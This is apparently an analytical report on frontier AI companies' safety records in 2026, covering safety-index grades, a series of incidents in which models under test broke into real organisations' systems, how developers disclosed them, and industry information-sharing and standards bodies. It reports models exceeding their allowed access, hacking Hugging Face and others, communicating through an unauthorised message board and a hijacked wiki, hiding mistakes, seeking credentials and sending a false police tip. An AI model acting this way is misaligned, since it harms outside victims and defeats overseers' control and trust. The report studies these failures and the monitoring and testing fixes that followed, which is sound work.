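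DeepSeek has since released a new generation, V4, so these figures do not describe its current models. Some evidence suggests that the weakness outlasted R1. In July 2025 the institute urged the company to fix its "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before the next release. A year later the reviewers still found that DeepSeek and Mistral did significantly worse than the others on safety benchmarks, and DeepSeek's grade for current harms had fallen from D to D-.

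DeepSeek has some time to adopt safety practices because its models are behind the frontier. When the institute chose companies for its index in April 2026, DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable, and the institute kept it in the index as an exception. DeepSeek's lateness is less dangerous than xAI's as long as its models stay behind the frontier.

### Mistral under European law

Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which regulates advanced AI more strictly than almost anywhere else. The main reason is that companies can comply with European law without making their safety framework fully public. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to send this framework to the AI Office but not to publish it in full. The index's reviewers see only public documents and survey answers, and Mistral did not answer the survey, so it could comply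 with the law and still get an F. The AI Office also could not impose fines until August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

Mistral's models did badly on safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run whatever the company publishes. Those scores contributed to its F for current harms, so secrecy cannot explain all of Mistral's result. The law sets no minimum score for such tests.

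Mistral's leaders have explained their reasons publicly. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, told The New York Times in 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence was about "creating God", and Mensch does not believe in God. While European governments were negotiating the AI Act in 2023, Mensch argued that the law should regulate products built with AI, not the underlying models. On that view, the company that deploys a model is responsible for its safety, and Mistral takes the same position on military work. This division of responsibility is reasonable for a model that can only do ordinary harm, since a hospital using the model knows more about its patients than Mistral does. It fails for a model that could help make a weapon, because whoever deploys the model may want to make one.

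### Why some companies are late

Cost does little to explain why some companies have not published frameworks. Alibaba has far more money than Cohere, yet Cohere has published a framework and Alibaba has not. Cost matters more for expensive practices, such as trials with human participants. No company, even among the leaders, ran such a trial to measure how much its flagship model in the index would help someone cause harm.

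A lack of safety staff could explain xAI's lateness, since the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. But a company decides how many people to hire, so a small team is as much a result of giving safety low priority as a cause of lateness. Alibaba and Z.ai have dedicated safety teams, but both got a D- for their frameworks.

Disbelief in the danger explains Mistral's record well but xAI's poorly. Musk has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). In its framework, xAI is more sceptical than Musk about loss of control, calling the exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", but it treats help with cyberattacks as a core risk. xAI explains its lighter approach by saying that safeguards should not get in the way of legitimate users. In the Grok 4.5 card, it promises "high-precision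 and non-intrusive safeguards" and says the card's primary purpose is to detail what the model can do. Inconvenience to users is relevant to what a model refuses, but not to whether xAI publishes a system card on time, since doing so inconveniences no user.

A company that releases a model's weights can't rely on hosted filters, but it can still write a safety framework and test for dangerous abilities before release. Meta published its framework while it was still releasing the weights of its best Llama models. Open developers also vary in how well they do on safety tests. Alibaba and Z.ai each got a C- for current harms, well above Mistral. xAI, which sells access to its flagship models through its own service, got an F.

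Weak pressure from customers better explains why xAI has left its framework without thresholds. The company can react quickly when its customers are angry. Its programming tool was found to be uploading users' entire directories, which one user reported included passwords and private documents. Willison, in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, writes that after a day of complaints the company disabled the feature and promised to delete the data. Customers could see that fault and were harmed by it, but they are not harmed when a framework lacks thresholds.

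Some companies may also do safety work that they do not publish. DeepSeek's original report on its R1 model, in January 2025, contained almost nothing on safety. When the company submitted the work to the journal Nature, the referees asked for more, and the version published in September described safety tests at some length. DeepSeek either already had the results or could produce them when asked. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, which may soon make it easier to find out what American companies do in private. Nothing comparable will give outsiders this view of Chinese companies.

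Several of these late adopters acted when someone they could not ignore demanded it. xAI revised its framework just before legal deadlines, and DeepSeek described its safety tests for a journal. Competitors' good examples seem to have had much less effect, which weakens Amodei's argument for a race to the top. But companies responding to a demand tend to supply only what was asked for, as xAI did when it adopted the EU's vocabulary without adding numbers.

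### What moved Meta

Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026 is the best evidence in the index that a late adopter can catch up, but the change in rank overstates its improvement. Meta's score rose by 0.22, less than half the size of either of DeepSeek's swings. Meta would have reached fourth place even if its score had not changed, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below Meta's earlier score.

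The score reflected some definite changes at Meta. The company published a framework that explained in more detail how its models might cause harm, ran more internal and external tests, and extended its bug bounty program to cover catastrophic risks. It also answered the institute's survey. The reviewers noted that Meta had begun to engage with the dangers of frontier AI, which they could not say of xAI or Mistral.

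The new laws probably contributed to Meta's improvement, given when its fuller framework appeared, but they cannot fully explain it, because xAI faced the same California law and fell. Meta also announced a new effort to develop superintelligence in mid-2025, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which, unlike Llama, ran only on Meta's own services. Safety work gives a company more control over a model that it hosts itself. This explanation fits the timing, though neither Meta nor the reviewers have given it as the reason. If it is right, Meta's example gives little reason to expect similar improvement from developers that continue to release their weights.

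Meta still scores about 0.7 below Google DeepMind. The reviewers praised its analysis of threats but found that it treats chemical and biological risks inadequately, does not disclose its thresholds and gives its board no power over releases.

Meta's results have not improved along with its policies so far. Between July 2025 and July 2026, its grades rose for risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Its grade for current harms, the only area that concentrates on how products perform in practice, fell from D+ to D-. A new indicator for major incidents may account for part of that fall, and one reviewer cited Meta's record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding.

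## The 2026 intrusions by AI models under test and how other developers responded

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Nine days after OpenAI admitted this, Anthropic reported three intrusions by its own models, and Meta and Google later confirmed others. Because the dates are unusually well documented, this is the clearest case so far of one developer's failure prompting another to act. Most of the other intrusions went unnoticed for weeks or months.

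Testers usually switch off some of a model's safeguards during hacking tests, so the barrier between the test and the internet becomes the main protection for everyone else.

### From Hugging Face to Anthropic in a week

Hugging Face was the first to announce the intrusion, on 16 July. Its staff knew that an AI agent had got in but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm about the company's own network. Investigators linked the alarm to Hugging Face's announcement the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

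OpenAI (2026) at first shared only preliminary findings. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing pressure for a fuller account. Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, wanted far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". OpenAI published its full account on 26 August.

On 23 July, before the details were available, Anthropic began searching its own past records for the problem that OpenAI had disclosed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Staff found suspicious records on the first day and stopped all hacking tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The incidents involved six runs,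 about one in 23,500.

On 27 July Anthropic notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It published its findings on 30 July and encouraged other developers to run similar reviews.

OpenAI's models had defeated the controls meant to keep them off the internet, whereas Anthropic's models had a connection that was accidentally left open. This fault was simpler than the one Anthropic was looking for, and Anthropic could find it while knowing very little about what had gone wrong at OpenAI. A short, early notice was enough to start the search, though Anthropic later used OpenAI's fuller account too.

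### One testing company, four developers

Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines were connected to the internet, and neither knew about the connection until Anthropic's review. On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company after an error by Irregular, which also tested Meta's models (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the public internet during tests by outside partners, including Irregular. In September Google confirmed three more cases. An Irregular spokesperson said that the same security issues had caused the incidents at Google and the other developers (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

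Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also each had at least one test in which an invented company shared its name with a real one, and the model attacked the real one. Irregular may have given the same exercise to all three customers, but the companies' accounts leave this unclear.

A shared supplier can give several developers the same fault, however careful each is with its own systems. From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. It later admitted that this effort had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

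But Irregular also warned other developers. It told Meta about the breach, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, and says it had notified all the relevant developers by the end of July, which was within days of hearing from Anthropic. Anthropic had learned of the problem from public announcements, while Meta and Google learned from a supplier's private message about intrusions they had apparently not found themselves. If the four developers had each made a separate mistake, Anthropic's discovery would have led directly to only one repair.

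The companies have been vague about who should have checked the connection. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) notes that the developers blamed a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular, while Irregular stressed that no model had escaped a sealed environment. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the two sides had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is probably the safest rule when two companies share a job, since each may otherwise assume the other has done it.

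### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI had several chances to stop its models before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted on-call staff to suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the staff traced it to the message board but decided the test could continue.

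On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The intrusion into Hugging Face began within a week.

Different people at OpenAI had therefore seen parts of the problem over six weeks, but nobody with the power to stop the tests had put them together. Anthropic began a search two days after news of OpenAI's failure, while the first warning had still not reached the people at OpenAI who needed it after more than five weeks. The comparison is somewhat generous to Anthropic, because a public announcement of a break-in is much harder to overlook than one odd result among thousands of test runs. Still, companies will have little to share with competitors if they cannot pass warnings between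 their own teams.

OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Given what happened to the alert in June, another one might not have been enough, so the changes to OpenAI's procedures seem at least as important. It is writing clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas in June the default was to let the test continue.

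### Pauses and new rules for testers

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Many research projects connected with hacking or with its forthcoming Astra model had to wait until they met a stricter security standard. The largest run was still on hold when OpenAI published its full account on 26 August.

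Anthropic described its own pauses at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own hacking tests. It had also suspended its riskier trial-and-error training tasks for several weeks. Staff used the time to build a monitor that blocks a model's escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* notes that Anthropic had earlier seen no immediate need to pause for safety reasons as long as developers followed its safeguards.

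It is hard to tell whether either company copied the other's pause. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests in July, before OpenAI announced a training pause, but disclosed its own training pause only after OpenAI's announcement. Each company also had its own incidents to deal with. Some of Anthropic's improvements came before the events of July. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of them for problems such as rewarding cheating.

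Anthropic's repairs are better evidence of learning, because it was fixing a weakness that had so far harmed only a competitor. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had shown the need to strengthen the test environment itself, even though none of the models in Anthropic's July report had needed to break out of one. Its researchers also used OpenAI's published details to simulate the Hugging Face incident and tested their own models in the simulations, where the newer ones did better.

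Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow a set of rules. By default, testers should use a sealed environment without internet access and verify before each evaluation that it is sealed. They should also run a live monitor that can end the evaluation.

Another rule is that testers should now write "You should not access the internet", which remains a valid instruction even if someone has left a connection open. Anthropic had told the Claude models that they had no internet access, and this false statement gave them a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise.

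Anthropic's rule is that testers should also confirm that a model can solve the task, because agents that are stuck tend to look for other ways to finish. OpenAI had published evidence for this five days earlier. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board at the time. Anthropic may have based its rule on OpenAI's data, but its own models had also looked elsewhere when they could not reach their targets.

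Rules like these could spread through the same vendors that spread the fault, since a vendor that has rebuilt its tests for one customer can easily reuse them for its other customers. Irregular is preparing its own guidance, and the industry standards body proposed that summer might eventually take over writing such rules.

### Outside reviewers and what they prompted

By 29 July OpenAI had brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to investigate how its models had behaved. The security company CrowdStrike was helping check OpenAI's understanding of the break-in. METR and Redwood published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. Anthropic announced on 30 July that it was discussing a similar review with METR.

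The agreement that followed gives METR eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. Anthropic says METR may read records from outside the period of the incidents and that employees may share confidential information with METR. These terms matter because a company that chose which records to hand over could hide or overlook a failure. The agreement also puts METR in the unusual position of having examined similar failures at two competitors.

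In August, while still collecting records for METR's review, Anthropic staff found a set that the July search had missed, in which the model also had internet access. It contained a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. Software picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to read. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

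Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, after re-running parts of the tests with the evidence changed, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had favoured whatever interpretation let them carry on. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

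Other developers need the September correction to know that they should look for the same fault in their own models. Anyone who relied on the July explanation might have checked only the test machines' internet connections. Anthropic says its wish to disclose quickly had limited the early analysis. Publishing in July was still the better choice, because Irregular could close the connection without knowing why the models had behaved as they did.

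### The disclosures of September and October

CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reported that OpenAI's internal review was already finding more cases by about the start of August. Outsiders still published some of OpenAI's incidents first. On 4 September, a group of researchers reported that agents had taken over a little-known German wiki to exchange messages. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the researchers counted about 18,000 posts and that OpenAI confirmed the incident. Soon afterwards, three of the researchers described a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a software distribution service, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

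On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, searched for other people's credentials or uploaded files to public websites. These incidents were less serious than the Hugging Face break-in, and several did not involve hacking. OpenAI was now publishing lesser failures that a developer could easily have kept to itself. It called the disclosure voluntary, though California and the EU already required reports of some serious incidents.

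OpenAI also set disclosure deadlines of six business days for straightforward incidents and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases involving other organisations will generally follow a slower process, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face could fall outside both deadlines. OpenAI may still issue an early notice, as it did in July. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if someone overrules their view that an incident should be public.

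Possible victims also began searching for intrusions. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated whether agents had used its sites the way they had used the German wiki. It found unauthorised edits by OpenAI agents and some failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a log of such cases, dates the first of those edits to 12 May.

Anthropic disclosed further incidents on 9 October, having discovered them in late September. A model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website, and another had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. The government processed none of the applications. In response to the disclosure, the White House's AI task force told all AI companies to report incidents immediately, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*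 (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force called this "not optional" but did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

### Google, xAI and the Chinese developers

Google's three intrusions took place in May. Google knew about them in July but confirmed them only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) quotes the newspaper as reporting that Google thought the intrusions did not warrant publication because they had caused no harm and the model had stopped each time it realised the company was real.

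That is a reason to think the intrusions were minor, but other developers can learn from minor intrusions too. The fact that the model stopped was also worth publishing. Anthropic had drawn attention to the same behaviour in one of its models, then re-ran the test and found that the model usually carried on. Google contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. The repair therefore didn't require publicity, but for about seven weeks nobody outside these companies could learn from what had happened.

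Google does not appear to have published a look-back review like Anthropic's. It has confirmed the incidents at Irregular, but it is unclear whether it also searched its other tests.

xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai do not appear to have published such a review either. Willison's log, which had reached 20 posts by 10 October, includes incidents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google but none from xAI or a Chinese developer. These companies may have looked and found nothing, or may never have looked. They may also run fewer tests of this kind, which would give their models fewer opportunities to break into anything but leave the companies knowing less about what those models can do. The lack of public reviews will matter more once other models reach comparable hacking ability, which OpenAI expects many to do soon, including ones that people can download.

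So far, only OpenAI and Anthropic are publicly known to have searched their own records broadly. Meta and Google have acknowledged intrusions that a supplier knew about.

### Fast learning or luck

| Incident | When it happened | How the developer found out | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 2026 | Its own security alert, 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three | April 2026 onwards | Look-back review, 23–24 July | 30 July |
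| Meta | Not given | Notice from Irregular | 5 August |
| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | Collecting records for METR, August | September |
| OpenAI, six more | October 2025 onwards | Not given | 16 September |
| Google | May 2026 | Probably the notice from Irregular, late July | 18 September |
| Anthropic, visa forms and police tip | May 2026 onwards | Review of test records, late September | 9 October |

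The dates can be read as encouraging, because few industries would expect a competitor to respond faster than Anthropic did. It began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, found the incidents a day later and published them within another week. By then Irregular was warning its other customers.

But the January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the first three went unnoticed for about three months. The developers, Irregular and the two victims Anthropic reached in July had all missed them. The discoveries began because Hugging Face detected the intruder and was willing to publish before it knew who was responsible. If OpenAI's agents had chosen a less watchful target, the other developers might have continued testing with an open connection for some time.

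Luck is only part of the explanation, because OpenAI's alarm on 19 July came from its own network. An investigation would probably have led to Hugging Face even if Hugging Face had said nothing. It is less certain that OpenAI would then have told the public. Google kept quiet about its intrusions when no victim had spoken up, and outsiders revealed OpenAI's agents on the German wiki.

The developers were much better at sharing discoveries than at making them. Anthropic could have run its search at any time, and the search took a day once someone had a reason to run it. If a routine check had caught the January intrusion that month, Irregular could have closed the connection before Anthropic's incidents in April and Google's in May. Anthropic and Irregular should have been making such a check anyway, and learning from competitors made up for its absence.

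OpenAI's public warning did not prevent further incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for several developers, ran hacking tests just afterwards, from 25 to 28 July, and deliberately gave the models internet access. In 122 attempts, it found 19 cases of unauthorised action on the live internet, most by Claude Mythos 5 and a few by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute knew of no resulting harm. Anthropic had found its own incidents the day before these tests began but did not publish them until two days after the tests ended. An earlier notice might have helped, although OpenAI's announcement had already given the institute good reason for caution.

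Irregular says it has fixed the known problems on its side, so that fault is probably gone. The broader problem of models under test acting on real systems lasted longer, even at Anthropic, which had searched hardest for it. Its model submitted one visa application in May and the other 19 in August, after the look-back review and while the company was adding new monitors. Anthropic had concentrated on tests that were supposed to be offline, but these models had live access to the web. It has since restricted that access as well, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

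## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned industry standards body

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, although the four companies had agreed in March 2025 to warn each other privately about dangers in their models. They made that agreement as members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members compete for the same customers and staff, so the Forum is a good test of how much rivals will deliberately tell each other. In 2026, three members began planning a body that would set safety standards for frontier developers.

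### The agreement of March 2025

The founders tasked the Forum with creating a secure way to share safety information, but reaching an agreement took 20 months. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers to settle on three categories of information they could exchange.

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or a weakness to data that an attacker has slipped into its training.
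- *Threats* are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers might be and how they operate.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with a biological weapon, hacking or acting autonomously.

As a simpler measure while the lawyers were working, the Forum helped notify the right researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks Anthropic had published and OpenAI's published reports on malicious users. Much of this information was public or soon would be, so the main benefit was probably that people who could fix the problems heard about them promptly.

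The fault behind several of the 2026 intrusions, an internet connection left open during a test, does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. The flaw was in the test equipment, not in a model, and no outsider was attacking the model. Members could have shared what their models did with the connection as a capability of concern, but other developers needed a warning to check their cables and settings. They received that warning through public announcements and a supplier. Forum members do not appear to have said that the Forum also carried it.

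### What members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker, and to build sets of test questions to go with the guidance.

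A developer can run a whole collection of jailbreaks against its own model in an afternoon and train its filters on those that work. Anthropic's researchers did much the same with known jailbreaks when they built their misuse filters. A company that received a rival's collection could skip much of the search for jailbreaks.

But outsiders cannot tell how much the members have shared. The Forum has not published the number of warnings, how long each took to reach the other members, or whether any member changed a model because of one. It writes that the information "has supported firms' efforts" to improve safety, which would be true even if the effect were very small. The sharing may have prevented serious misuse, or it may have added little to what members already had.

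The Forum could publish better evidence without revealing anything dangerous. It could report how long members typically take to warn the others after discovering a jailbreak, and how many members' models the jailbreak worked on initially and three months later. If a jailbreak worked on four models at first and none later, the exchange probably helped. An outside tester would need to confirm the figures, since members would be reluctant to publish bad ones.

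In April 2026, members used the Forum for a more commercial purpose, to fight the copying of their models. In distillation, a company sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can give it many of the original model's abilities. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many people suspected distillation when the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and it almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Copying costs every member money, and a member gives up no advantage by telling the others which accounts look suspicious.

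Preventing copying also serves safety, because a copy can have the original's abilities without the filters that run alongside it. Still, the case suggests that companies share most readily when doing so protects their business. It is only one case, and members had been sharing jailbreaks for some time before it. But sharing a jailbreak also gives up little competitive advantage, since customers rarely choose a chatbot for how well it refuses to help people build bombs. A better test of the agreement would be whether a member privately warns its rivals about an embarrassing failure, or gives them a safeguard that was expensive to develop.

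### Why competitors hesitate to share

Competition law is the clearest limit on what the members can do together. American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is unlikely to break either law. Agreeing with a rival to delay a model, or to pass on the cost of a filter to customers, would be much riskier, even if both companies were thinking only of safety. The Forum writes that its procedures ensure compliance, and it has limited the agreement to a few severe dangers. Because of this caution, the agreement helps companies find faults but does not commit them to slow down together when they find a bad one.

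In 2015 the US Congress gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. Congress had malicious software in mind rather than AI models that can help someone develop a pathogen. A similar exemption for AI could let companies discuss remedies and release dates more freely, but it would also give them a chance to collude.

Forum members will probably learn about each other's problems sooner than about each other's solutions, because describing a fix is more likely to expose trade secrets than describing a fault. A jailbreak reveals little about how a company trained its model, whereas a detailed account of a fix may reveal the company's data, its methods and the cost of running its systems. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property, but a company can protect its secrets most easily by not sharing them.

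Legal liability can discourage companies from sending or receiving warnings. A company that describes a fault in writing creates a document that could be used against it in court, and a company that receives the warning can no longer claim it did not know about the fault. The 2025 announcement mentions "necessary legal protections" without explaining them. The Forum's slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish voluntary sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, from incident reports that a company must send to an authority. The Forum takes no part in compulsory reporting, and it advises governments not to design sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a duty to report.

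That advice is sensible up to a point, because companies would mention fewer weaknesses if they had to file a report each time. But it also means six companies could all know about a serious danger without the government knowing. The Forum's mandate includes sharing with governments, and according to the February update, it intends to set up secure channels to them as needed.

A description of a fault can also show people how to exploit it, so the Forum shares such information through confidential channels and limits its membership. It also plans to develop tools that are too sensitive to publish and to share them selectively. These precautions are reasonable, but they keep the information from developers that may have the weakest safeguards.

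### Developers outside the Forum

xAI is not a member, nor are Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Except for Moonshot, which the Future of Life Institute did not grade, these are the companies with the lowest scores in its index. Amazon is the only member of the Forum that the index leaves out apart from Microsoft, so the overlap is striking: the Forum connects the graded companies that already did best.

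Developers outside the Forum are also not far behind in ability. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tests as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier (*Updates on AISI's work*). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A lesson that takes a year to leave the Forum would therefore reach these developers after their models had become dangerous in the same way.

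In February 2026 the Forum announced that it would try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. xAI would be the obvious candidate. Chinese companies would be much harder to include, because a jailbreak that works on a Chinese model may also work on an American one, and members would worry about who else received it. The campaign against copying makes this harder still, because members are using the channel that could carry warnings to Chinese developers to catch them copying.

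### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

On 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He argued that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain was probably only a few years away. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his proposal for an American body that would test the most advanced models before release and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

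Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test each one for hacking, for help with biological weapons and for deception. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a legal condition of selling a frontier model in the United States. The rules would apply to any model above a certain level of ability, open or closed, from any country. Independent experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

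The proposal borrows from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokerages fund FINRA, which writes rules for them and fines firms that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. US law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to belong, so a firm that dislikes the rules cannot simply leave.

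The timing was partly due to the government's improvised decisions that summer. An export-control order had frozen Anthropic's strongest models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without an established procedure. A standards body would at least tell companies in advance what they had to do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman broadly agreed on outside tests before release and on a body to set standards. Amodei preferred a government agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models.

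Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports the plan and that Altman and Musk have spoken favorably of it. Kahn also gives reasons FINRA may be a poor example. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it did not label any, although a consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits counted at least 13 that deserved it. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules.

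An AI body would depend on even fewer companies for its money. If three developers provided most of the budget, any one of them could seriously damage the body by withdrawing. Independent directors would help, but they would still need money for the computers and staff to test models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory.

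### The companies go ahead without the government

The Trump administration considered a version of the plan in July. According to Kahn, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the SEC would have supervised the new body, as it supervises FINRA. But Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration.

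The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their talks before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

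They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan describes three planned functions: setting standards for tests before release, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. These would fill some of the gaps the Forum leaves. The Forum's members decide for themselves what to share, whereas a rule specifying which incidents to report, to whom and by when could have revealed Google's three intrusions in the summer. Certified auditors could check whether a developer had made a change after a warning.

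The companies have not explained how the Authority would enforce any of this. FINRA's power comes from the law that makes brokers join. The Authority has lost the government's support, so it could expel a member that broke its rules but could not stop that member from selling its models. Government supervision might also have given the companies some protection under competition law, since American courts have held that the SEC's oversight can displace antitrust rules in parts of the securities business. Without that supervision, a joint rule on when members may release their models would carry more legal risk than anything the Forum does.

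Five days after the report about the Authority, the White House produced its own agreement. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary. It focuses on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

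The accord could give the Authority a useful role, because somebody has to decide who is qualified to do the audits. But the White House task force wants frontier developers to hire auditors by 31 December. If the Authority opens in 2027, companies will have chosen their auditors before it can certify any.

The Authority does not appear to have opened by early December 2026, and the late September reports are still the most recent public account of its plans. It is also unclear whether Meta or xAI will join. Both signed the accord, but neither is among the three companies behind the Authority. Of the two, only Meta belongs to the Forum.

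### Whether the Authority would shut out rivals

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez thinks everyone agrees that AI needs rules, and that the dispute is about who writes them and whose interests they protect.

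The worry is reasonable because meeting a standard costs a small company about as much as a large one. If tests and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of its revenue on them, and one with $200 million would spend 10%. The leading companies could also write standards around their own methods. For instance, they might require a filter that runs on the developer's computers, but a developer that releases its model's weights could not guarantee that everyone using the model goes through the filter.

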